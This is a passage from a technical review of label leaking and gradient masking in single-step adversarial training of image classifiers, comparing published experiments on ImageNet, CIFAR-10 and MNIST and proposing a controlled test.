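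The toy model matches the ImageNet results less closely at small budgets. A step of size $\epsilon$ changes its margin by $-2\epsilon + 500\epsilon^3$, which is positive only above about 0.063, or 63% of the full budget. The ImageNet network already gained 9.6 points at a budget of 2, an eighth of the largest it had trained on. If a bend in the loss explains that gain, the bend must come much closer to the clean image than it does in the toy model.

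### Can a classifier read the label from gradient signs?

*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* gives a reason to expect the perturbations for each class to share a pattern. Images of one class produce similar activations in a network, so the gradients of the scores should be nearly constant within the class. The true-label term should then push the pixels in a similar direction for each image.

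The writer tested this on MNIST using an untrained three-layer network with random weights. For each digit, the writer computed the sign of the loss gradient, added 1, and clipped the result to between 0 and 1, which left a black-and-white pattern without the digit itself. The writer then used a simple linear classifier to try to recover the true label from these patterns alone.

The post cites "96% validation error" as confirmation, but this must be a slip for 96% accuracy. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of about 90%, so an error of 96% would be worse than chance.

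On that reading, the result is strong but limited. The linear classifier could use the pattern because it was a separate model given another network's gradients. It also received the perturbation without the image, while a network under attack has to find the pattern in the combined pixels. The image also affects its own gradient by determining which units are active, so some of the 96% may come from the digit's shape rather than the label in the formula. The post doesn't report a control that computes the signs with randomly chosen labels and checks how often the classifier still recovers the true one.

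### Do perturbations carry the patterns of a class?

Peer-reviewed work gives better evidence that perturbations contain class information, though for a different kind of attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
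3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

With random targets, the visible object gives almost no information about the new label. With a fixed rule, relying on the object lowers test accuracy, because a network that learned to call dogs "cats" would misclassify real dogs. A good test score must therefore come mostly from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images of the target class. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the new classifier scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with a fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

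Two other groups have repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where chance accuracy is 10%. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) did so in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) did so in a preprint, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

| Source of the perturbed training images | Random targets | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
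| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Kumano and colleagues, per-pixel budget | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, perturbations designed not to transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The first three rows are convincing evidence that ordinary perturbations carry class patterns. A small part of the result with random targets could have another explanation, since a perturbation may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. That explanation is much less plausible under the fixed rule, because the visible features then point to the wrong class.

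The last row shows that some perturbations carry no such patterns. Crawford and colleagues followed a design by Preetum Nakkiran, in which the attack must fool one network but leave the predictions of separately trained copies unchanged. New classifiers learned nothing useful from these perturbations. The random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training also returned 86% of the images to their original class, compared with 4.5% for ordinary perturbations.

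How common such perturbations are depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack moved the average output of four other copies of the network, as a fraction of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes involved. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks moved that average by less than a tenth of the distance at a budget of 1, but only 0.2% did at a budget of 8. On an adversarially trained network, 37% still did at a budget of 8, so class patterns shared between networks may explain attacks less fully on the kind of network that leaks labels.

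Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small pieces of things people can recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features, because a useful feature should also let a network learn good general representations.

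Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a new network can learn from perturbations how to classify clean images. Label leaking does not require this. It requires only that the network under attack can infer the label from attacked images, and a quirk of that network's weights might make this possible just as well as a real feature of dogs.

In another respect, a leak requires more than these targeted attacks do. They add patterns of a class and then use that class as the label, so pattern and label agree. FGSM pushes the image away from its true class, but the label stays the same. If a network processed attacked photographs in the same way as clean ones, this would push it towards the wrong answer. To gain accuracy from the perturbation, it must treat a change that makes an image "less like a dog" as evidence for a dog, while still recognising ordinary dogs. The cubic term in the toy model does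 this by making a slight rise in $t$ favour +1 and a large rise favour −1.

Theory has begun to explain why the patterns are there. For a network with one hidden layer, two classes and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another, Spencer Frei and colleagues had already shown that training leads to a linear decision boundary. Kumano and colleagues used that result to derive the perturbation of length $\epsilon$ towards a target label $y^{adv}$:

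$$\eta = \epsilon\, y^{adv}\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \big\rVert}$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the training images and their labels, and every weight $\lambda_k$ is positive. As in logistic regression, only two perturbations exist, one for each target label. Here they have a visible origin: each is a blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

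Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise, so there was no picture to learn from. With a per-pixel budget, classifiers trained on these images scored 31.9% on real MNIST digits and 26.2% on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, well above the 10% chance level. They scored 9.7% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbation alone was not enough for them to learn to classify colour photographs.

This theory makes strict assumptions and allows only perturbations much smaller than those used in practice. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed the restrictions on the data and perturbation size. They also analysed a single gradient step, which brings the theory closer to FGSM, although they kept the gradient's relative sizes instead of taking signs. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder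 of limited size. The weights now depend on the image being attacked, so each perturbation combines the same training images differently. A network trained on these perturbations agrees with one trained on clean data on inputs that are far enough from both networks' decision boundaries and for which the leading terms of the networks' scores have the same sign.

The theorem requires the hidden layer's width to grow at least with the square of the number of inputs. For Inception v3, which takes 268,203 pixel values, that would mean roughly 70 billion units, before constant and logarithmic factors. In experiments on artificial data, about 100 units were enough, so the requirement may be far stricter than necessary. The theorem also assumes that the attacked network was trained normally on clean images. It explains how class information gets into a one-step perturbation, but not how adversarial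 training changes the shape of the loss so that the network can use that information.

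## Does the effect need the true label, or only a curved loss?

Researchers have offered two explanations for why a network can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the effect to the label, arguing that FGSM changes an image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to infer the class from the change. Na and colleagues, who saw the effect in a network whose training attack never used the true label, attribute it to the shape of the loss and call it "a natural result of the adversarial training". If they are right, removing the true label from the training attack will not prevent the effect.

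### The gradient along the step

A full FGSM step is a good attack only if the gradient further along the step resembles the gradient at the clean image. Na and colleagues tested this on 128 random CIFAR-10 test images by measuring the correlation between the gradient at each clean image and the gradient at its attacked version. A correlation near 1 means that the original direction is still good for raising the loss, while a negative correlation means that moving further in that direction tends to lower it.

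Na and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet trained on least-likely-class steps. The average correlation fell faster along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and it was slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3. In that range a larger step should reduce the loss, which is how they explain the gain in accuracy. They also found that the gradient at an image's FGSM version stayed highly correlated with the gradient at its least-likely-class version, even at large budgets, so training against one attack should curve the loss in much the same way for the other. They concluded that label leaking can always happen in networks trained on one-step examples.

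The correlation is only a rough guide to whether the loss is falling. If $g(r)$ is the gradient after a step of size $r$, the slope of the loss along the FGSM direction is

$$\varphi'(r) = \sum_i g_i(r)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g_i(0)\big)$$

The derivative $\varphi'$ counts every pixel value equally, whereas the correlation gives more weight to pixel values with large slopes at the clean image. Suppose six pixel values have slopes of 3, −3, 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the clean image, and −1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1 after the step. The correlation is −0.17, but the loss is still rising, because $\varphi'$ is 2. A slightly negative average correlation is therefore weak evidence that the loss has started to fall.

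The budgets are a bigger problem. The 110-layer network whose FGSM accuracy exceeded its clean accuracy scored 86.0% on FGSM images at a budget of 2 and 95.2% at a budget of 16. The negative correlation can explain this increase only if that network's loss kept falling over a much wider range than 1 to 3, or if nearly all of the improvement came just above 2. The 20-layer network that supplied the correlations scored only 81.5% on its own FGSM images at a budget of 16, which is probably below its clean accuracy, so a slightly negative correlation does not seem to be enough to produce the effect.

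Stronger evidence comes from a transfer test, in which Na and colleagues made FGSM images with one network and showed them to another. All the networks were 20-layer ResNets, the budget was 16, and the networks that made the images started training from different random weights. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly:

| Network under attack | FGSM images from an ordinary network | FGSM images from an adversarially trained network |
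|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 66.7% | 82.7% |

Both networks do better on FGSM images from a separate adversarially trained network than on those from an ordinary one, by 16.0 points for the adversarially trained network and 15.4 points for the ordinary network. The ordinary network never trained on such images, so its gain can't come from recognising a familiar pattern. The simpler explanation for both gains is that adversarial training makes a network's FGSM images less harmful to other networks in general.

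### How a network can weaken its own attack

Tramèr and colleagues explain why training would have this result. Single-step adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J_\theta\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_\theta(x, y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The network's weights affect both the loss and the attack, so training can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss, or its gradient at the clean image can point in a direction that does not raise the loss much, while other perturbations within the budget still do. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what the designer wanted.

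They looked for this solution in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class steps. Using 1,000 random test images, they compared the one-step attack with an iterative one:

| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss the iterative attack reached | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between the two perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
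| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

After adversarial training, the single step captured less of the available loss and had almost nothing in common with the iterative perturbation. The gradient was larger than before (last row), so the loss had not simply become flat around each image. However, the gradient pointed less reliably toward high loss.

If the misleading gradients are confined to a small region around the clean image, an attacker can leave that region before calculating one. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that does this. It moves every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$ at random, then spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary sign step:

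$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value. The attack still needs only one gradient. With a budget of 16, they set $\alpha$ to 8 and used the least likely class in the gradient step. On 10,000 test images, the error rates were as follows:

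| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then least-likely-class step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two least-likely-class steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 network had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under the plain single-step attack, so the attack appeared to do little damage. Adding a random step first raised the error to 64.8%. This was higher than the error from two gradient steps, so for this network the gradient at the clean image was a worse first direction than a random one. The opposite held for an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused 41.6% error and the random version caused 37.5%. The toy model from the previous section behaves like Inception v3. With $\alpha$ at half the budget, the random-step attack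 makes it misclassify the image at $s = 0.11$ in half of all draws, while FGSM never does.

None of this depends on the true label, since the training attack did not use it. Tramèr and colleagues found the same solution on MNIST after training with predicted-label FGSM, which they chose to avoid label leaking. One of their networks misclassified 4.3% of digits under FGSM and 40.6% when a random step came first. The MNIST result is a weaker test than it sounds, though, because a trained network's prediction on a digit is almost always the true label, so predicted-label and true-label FGSM are nearly the same attack there.

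The weak-attack solution also leaves part of the original result unexplained. A completely harmless attack leaves accuracy at the clean level, which is enough to explain why the least-likely-class network lost only a few points on ImageNet. Such an attack can't explain why the FGSM network gained up to twelve points, which requires the attack to turn some wrong predictions into correct ones.

### Accuracy that rises with the budget

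Kurakin and colleagues' results contain another sign of curvature. In their main test of least-likely-class training, Inception v3 scored 77.6% on clean images, then 73.5%, 74.0%, 74.5% and 73.9% at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Raising the budget from 2 to 8 made the attack less effective, with the model classifying a net 500 more of the 50,000 images correctly. This shouldn't happen if the loss kept rising along the step.

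The most natural explanation for the higher accuracy at the larger budget is a loss that rises and then dips along the step. More training at that budget can't be the reason, because the bell curve used to draw the training budgets gives values near 2 about 1.6 times as often as values near 8. The attack can't have added information about the true label either, because it never used that label. Accuracy rises only very slightly in a deeper version of the network (75.4% at a budget of 2, 75.7% at 4 and 75.6% at 8), so the size of the dip seems to vary between networks.

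Kurakin and colleagues may still be partly right that label leaking causes such rises when the attack uses the true label. Another network trained on least-likely-class steps was scored after 90,000 training steps. Its accuracy on FGSM images rose by 3.3 points, from 72.9% to 76.2%, as the budget increased from 2 to 8. The rise in the main test with the least-likely-class step was 1.0 point. The true label may have added to the effect of curvature, although the two networks had trained for different lengths of time.

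### Do the explanations conflict?

The explanations based on the true label and on a curved loss conflict less than the papers' wording suggests. The earlier linear classifier example showed that label information is useless without curvature, so an explanation based on the label needs curvature too.

Curvature can, in principle, raise accuracy without the true labels. Suppose a network classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly, and its loss is curved mainly around those images, so that predicted-label FGSM makes it misclassify only 20 of them. On the other 240, the attack pushes away from the wrong class, and 60 images land in the right one. Accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. However, in the published accuracy tables of Kurakin et al. and Na et al., the least-likely-class step, which also doesn't use true labels, never raises accuracy above its level on clean images.

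Na and colleagues left the true label out of training, but their FGSM test still used it. When the same network was tested with the least-likely-class step, its accuracy stayed below its clean accuracy. Their results therefore do not show that the effect can occur when neither training nor testing uses the true label.

There is also a way for a network to learn to use the label from an attack that doesn't contain it. In the notation of the previous section, the least-likely-class step moves in the direction

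$$-\nabla J(x, y_{LL}) = \nabla z_{LL} - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

before taking signs. In the earlier example, where classes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the coefficients are:

| Attack | Coefficient of $\nabla z_A$ | Coefficient of $\nabla z_B$ | Coefficient of $\nabla z_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class step, any true label | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| FGSM, true label A | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
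| FGSM, true label B | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

If the network predicts class A for an image, the least-likely-class step pushes hardest against A. On CIFAR-10 the prediction is right over 90% of the time, so during training, images pushed against A usually have the true label A. The network could learn to take such a push as a sign that the label is A. When the network mistakes an image of class B for A, FGSM uses the true label and pushes against B, so the learned association favours the correct class. The least-likely-class step would push against A on the same image and reinforce the mistake.

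This would produce the pattern that Na and colleagues found, with accuracy higher than on clean images under FGSM but not under the least-likely-class step. None of these studies tested this directly. The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* suggests a related route, that images of one class may tend to share the same least likely class, so the target itself reveals the true class. Both routes explain what a network might learn from label-free training, but neither makes the label-free attack itself leak.

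### The experiment that would separate them

A clean test would be to train three networks that differ only in the label used in the FGSM formula: the true label, the predicted label or a random one. Researchers would then test each network on examples built with each type of label, at the same perturbation sizes.

Random labels are the most informative choice. When a network is trained with them, the perturbation carries no information about the true class, so the network has no reason to learn to link the two. If that network still did better on true-label FGSM images than on clean ones, that would be strong evidence that a curved loss is enough to produce the effect. At test time, a network that reads the label from the perturbation should often answer with the random label, even though that label is usually wrong. If curvature only makes the attack harmless, the network should give roughly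 the same answers as on clean images.

Published results fill in part of this grid. The appendix of Kurakin and colleagues compares Inception v3 networks trained for 90,000 steps on different one-step attacks, and tests these five with true-label FGSM. At a budget of 8 the results were:

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% | −38.9 points |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 85.3% | +10.4 points |
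| Predicted-label FGSM | 76.4% | 40.9% | −35.5 points |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% | +0.1 points |
| Least-likely-class step | 76.3% | 76.2% | −0.1 points |

Only the network trained with the true label clearly exceeds its clean accuracy. The random-class network's 0.1-point lead over its own clean accuracy is within the margin of error. On ImageNet, using the true label in the training attack seems to add about nine points, since that network reaches 85.3% and the two trained on target classes reach about 76%. This is good evidence for Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, and against the idea that any one-step training is enough to push accuracy well above the clean figure. The contrast with CIFAR-10 could reflect how often each network's predictions are right. On ImageNet they are wrong about a quarter of the time, which would make the predicted class a less reliable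 clue to the label.

The predicted-label row is hard to explain. The two attacks differ only on misclassified images, so the network had trained on much the same attack used in the test. Yet FGSM made it misclassify at least 46% of the images it had classified correctly. This network had not learned the weak-attack solution that Tramèr and colleagues saw on MNIST. Changing only the label in the training formula, from predicted to true, raised FGSM accuracy from 40.9% to 85.3%. This is the paper's closest thing to a controlled comparison, but with only one training run for each label, something else may have gone wrong with the predicted-label network.

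### The link to catastrophic overfitting

Later work on catastrophic overfitting shows label information and a curved loss acting together. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse during FGSM training. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD falls to about zero while accuracy on FGSM images rises sharply. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, produced it in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8, the collapsed network scored 75.9% on clean images, 99.3% on FGSM images and 0.1% under PGD. They then gave each image a random label, used it to compute the FGSM perturbation, and checked whether the network answered with that label. Guessing would match the label 10% of the time. The network's answers matched it up to about 40% of the time at a budget of 8, and those of a network trained at 16 matched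 it more than 90% of the time. In an example from the network trained at 16, small steps lowered the probability of the label used in the attack but steps close to the full budget raised it, so the loss was curved.

He and colleagues think this "self-fitting" could be a primary cause of the collapse. Removing one channel from the first layer of the network trained at a budget of 8 cut FGSM accuracy by 86.3 points and barely changed clean accuracy. When training then continued, some robustness to PGD returned for a while. This supports a causal role, but the random-label score kept climbing after the collapse, so some of the label use may be a consequence. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (ICCV 2025) adds that, after the collapse, label information from certain samples can transfer to other images and make them much more likely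 to receive the intended label. It proposes removing this information during training. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, instead blame an imbalance between the attack and the training that responds to it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, still describe catastrophic overfitting as a frequent failure of fast adversarial training.

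## Does keeping the true label out of the attack solve the problem?

To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues proposed computing the perturbation without the true label. This should keep the attack from revealing the label to the network during testing, and keep the network from learning to infer labels from perturbations during training. It helps less in testing than one might expect, and in training on CIFAR-10 it can fail completely.

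### What can replace the true label?

Besides the predicted label and the least likely class, Kurakin and colleagues tried steps towards a random class and steps that raise the entropy of the predictions, making the network less certain whatever its first choice is. A further substitute is Miyato and colleagues' attack on the whole list of class probabilities, which comes from their work on virtual adversarial training. With a per-pixel budget, its objective is

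$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[ -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x + \delta) \Big]$$

No label appears in it, so it also works on unlabelled images. Subtracting the entropy of the clean predictions, which does not depend on $\delta$, turns the bracket into the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The KL divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so the clean image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. A plain sign step from there would change nothing, so the attacker has to add noise first or use second derivatives. Suppose noise changes the predictions from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The coefficients of the three score gradients are then the changes in the predictions, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the step pushes the predictions further in the direction the noise had already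 moved them. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this attack but report no results for it.

An attack that replaces the true label with a chosen target class must also subtract the signed gradient, whereas an attack on the true or predicted class adds it. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) cites label leaking as the reason for using a target class, but its printed formula keeps the plus sign. If the network gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is C, that formula gives A's score a coefficient of +0.7 and C's a coefficient of −0.9, which would make the network more confident in A. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since the attack cut an undefended network's accuracy to 22.1%.

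### Testing without the true label

Because predicted-label FGSM differs from FGSM only on clean errors, replacing one with the other can change the score by at most the clean error rate:

$$\big| A_{adv}(\text{FGSM}) - A_{adv}(\text{predicted-label FGSM}) \big| \le 1 - A_{clean}$$

The FGSM-trained ImageNet network scored 88.7% under FGSM at a budget of 8 and misclassified 23.4% of clean images. Using the predicted label changes the attack only on those misclassified images, so the network would have scored at least 65.3% under predicted-label FGSM, still far above the 31% to 37% of an ordinary network under FGSM.

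An extreme case makes the weakness clearer. Imagine a network that reads the perturbation perfectly and always answers with the label used in the attack. It would score 100% under FGSM, which should make any researcher suspicious. Under predicted-label FGSM it would repeat its own clean predictions, so its adversarial accuracy would exactly equal its clean accuracy. It would look perfectly robust, and nothing in the score would hint at a problem. (The toy model also had equal scores on clean and predicted-label FGSM images, although its robust accuracy was only a sixth as high.)

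Another objection is that predicted-label FGSM pushes a misclassified image away from a wrong class, which can make the prediction right. Such corrections raise adversarial accuracy without any leak. They can't raise robust accuracy, and the image-by-image count that Carlini and colleagues recommend excludes them, because it includes only images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. That count is the same for FGSM and predicted-label FGSM, since the two attacks are identical on every image that the network classifies correctly before the attack. A network that infers labels from the perturbation would still do well, however, because on those images the predicted label is the true one.

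The least-likely-class step avoids this particular weakness, but it is still a single step. Kurakin and colleagues chose it for their final models, and they tested networks trained on it with both the one-step and the iterative version:

| Test attack | Training | Clean | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
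| | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

(The iterative results come from 140,000 training steps, slightly fewer than the usual 150,000.)

At a budget of 16, adversarial training added 44.4 points of accuracy against the single-step attack but only 0.8 points, or about 400 of 50,000 photographs, against the iterative attack. Neither attack uses the true label, so neither can leak it, but the network is still almost defenceless against the iterative attack.

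### Training on ImageNet without the true label

The 2016 paper's appendix, which compares networks after 90,000 training steps, also covers other training attacks and other budgets. The test attack for all the rows below was FGSM with the true label:

| Training attack | Clean | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random normal noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
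| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Predicted-label FGSM | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Entropy | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Least-likely-class step | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

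Based on this evidence, Kurakin and colleagues recommend training on steps towards a random class or the least likely one. Networks trained in these two ways lost at most about four points of accuracy under attack, and their clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. A network trained using the predicted label, which the paper recommends for testing, scored only 2.5 to 3.3 points above one with no adversarial training.

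The paper doesn't explain this surprising result. The slight difference between the training and test attacks isn't the only cause, because the network also failed to learn to resist its own training attack, predicted-label FGSM. By the inequality above, its accuracy under that attack at a budget of 8 is at most 40.9 + 23.6 = 64.5%, about 12 points below its clean accuracy.

Wrong predictions during training don't seem to be enough of an explanation either. They would dilute the training by making some of the attacked images harmless. But unless the network did much worse on its training images than on test images, most attacked images would still have been ordinary FGSM images.

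The entropy row makes the result harder to explain. The entropy attack multiplies the gradient of each class's score by $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of that class and $H$ is the entropy of the predictions. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the coefficients are −0.31, 0.16 and 0.15. Predicted-label FGSM gives −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the two attacks push in almost the same direction here. They are less similar with 1,000 classes, because the entropy attack puts relatively more weight on unlikely ones. Even so, it is hard to see why training on one of them should give a score almost 20 points higher.

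Evidence from a smaller dataset suggests that using the predicted label is not the cause of the problem. Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8 and equal numbers of clean and attacked images. One network appears to have been trained on FGSM images built from predicted labels and another on FGSM images built from true labels, although the paper distinguishes them only by whether label leaking was taken into account.

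| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, true label | 87.4% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 87.1% | 78.6% | 13.5% |
| PGD | 83.9% | 45.4% | 36.1% |

Here predicted-label training works against FGSM and also removes the excess over clean accuracy. The paper doesn't specify which label the test attack used for each network, but this hardly matters because, by the same inequality, a network that scores 78.6% with one kind of label must score at least 65.7% with the other. That is more than three times the ordinary network's score. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST network also became resistant to FGSM after predicted-label training.

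The most likely explanation for the ImageNet result may be a fault in that one run, such as an error in the code that generated the attacked images. This is conjecture, but it fits the fact that the network did only slightly better than those trained on random noise. Until someone tests it by repeating the run, the result is weak evidence against using predicted labels.

Davchev and colleagues' true-label network also shows the limits of changing the label only in testing. If its 88.5% accuracy was measured under true-label FGSM, its accuracy under predicted-label FGSM would have been at least 75.9%. But its accuracy under PGD was 0.2%.

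### Training on CIFAR-10 without the true label

Na and colleagues had already found a CIFAR-10 network that trained on least-likely-class steps and still did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, found a larger excess. They trained six copies of a wide ResNet at a budget of 8, using three one-step attacks with and without a random start, which means adding uniform noise to the image before computing the gradient. One of the attacks was a step towards the "most confusing" class, the most probable class other than the true one. The tests used the true label and no random start:

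| Training attack | Random start | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least-likely-class step | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most-confusing-class step | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most-confusing-class step | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

(The low clean accuracy in the first row may be due to the training batches, which contained only attacked images.)

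The third row is the strongest evidence that keeping the true label out of the training attack is not enough. That attack did not aim at or away from the true class, yet FGSM corrected at least 530 of the network's 740 clean errors. The network also shows signs of catastrophic overfitting.

Adding the random start made far more difference than changing the label. The network in the second row trained with the true label, and its FGSM accuracy was 34 points below its clean accuracy. This counts against the view that the label in the perturbation is the whole problem, because a random start doesn't hide the label well. Suppose the noise moves a pixel value by $u$, anywhere between −8 and +8, and the attack then adds 8 and clips the total to the budget. The total is 8 if $u$ is positive and $8 + u$, which is still above zero, if $u$ is negative. So the noise reduces the average movement to 6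 but never reverses the direction that the gradient gave it.

The noise changes the point at which the attacker computes the gradient, so a network can no longer resist the attack by curving the loss along one predictable path from the clean image. The success of the random start therefore favours the curved-loss explanation, at least on CIFAR-10, though the noise also makes the perturbation less predictable.

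Keeping the true label out of the attack isn't a complete remedy. Wang and Zhang report severe label leaking and gradient masking in one-step training on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 at budgets such as 12 or 16. On ImageNet they switched to two steps of 8.

### Is a label-free attack strong enough to train on?

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* objects to the remedy on different grounds. Adversarial training needs strong attacks, and in its experiments FGSM with the true label did more damage than a step towards the least likely class or a random one. This held on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, for ordinary networks and for networks trained on any of the three attacks, so the paper kept true-label FGSM. It did not test FGSM with the predicted label. That would have been the natural compromise, because it does the same damage to every image the network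 classifies correctly.

Wang and Zhang found the same ranking on CIFAR-10. Their network trained on FGSM with a random start scored 55.8% under FGSM, 55.4% under the most-confusing-class step and 75.5% under the least-likely-class step. They suggest that a small perturbation can rarely turn an image into something that looks very different.

The ranking is reversed on ImageNet. An ordinary Inception v3 kept 31% to 37% accuracy under FGSM and 27% to 31% under the least-likely-class step. The gap is much wider for iterative attacks. At a budget of 16, the adversarially trained network of Kurakin and colleagues kept 23.2% accuracy when the attack used the true label and 1.5% when it aimed at the least likely class. The objection is sound for small datasets with few classes, but an attack does not always need the true label to be strong.

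To make up for the risk of leaking, *Gray-box Adversarial Training* proposes taking some of the attacks from earlier versions of the network. The procedure saves a copy whenever the training loss has fallen by 0.2, until the loss reaches 0.5, and uses each copy in turn for a quarter of a pass through the data. The paper then tests the finished network on FGSM images from many stages of training and reports the lowest accuracy:

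| Dataset and training | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 56.1% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, gray-box | 79.3% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, gray-box | 65.4% | 67.4% |

These are large improvements against one-step attacks. In the last row, though, the accuracy of the paper's CIFAR-100 network rises with the perturbation budget, which robust accuracy can't do. The paper defines label leaking as higher accuracy at larger perturbations, so by that definition the network shows label leaking.

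### Two defences designed to avoid leaking

Wang and Zhang built a full defence on the most-confusing-class step with a random start. They call it bilateral adversarial training because it also changes the labels, moving part of the weight from the true class to the other classes. If the other classes share that weight equally, the standard CIFAR-10 setting gives the true class a weight of 0.5 and each of the other nine about 0.056.

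The attack still depends on the true label, because the attacker must know the true class to exclude it. In the earlier example, where classes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target is B if the true class is A. If the true class is B or C, the target is A, the network's first choice. A push towards the first choice therefore reveals that the first choice is wrong. In principle a network could learn to use this, though there is no sign that these networks did.

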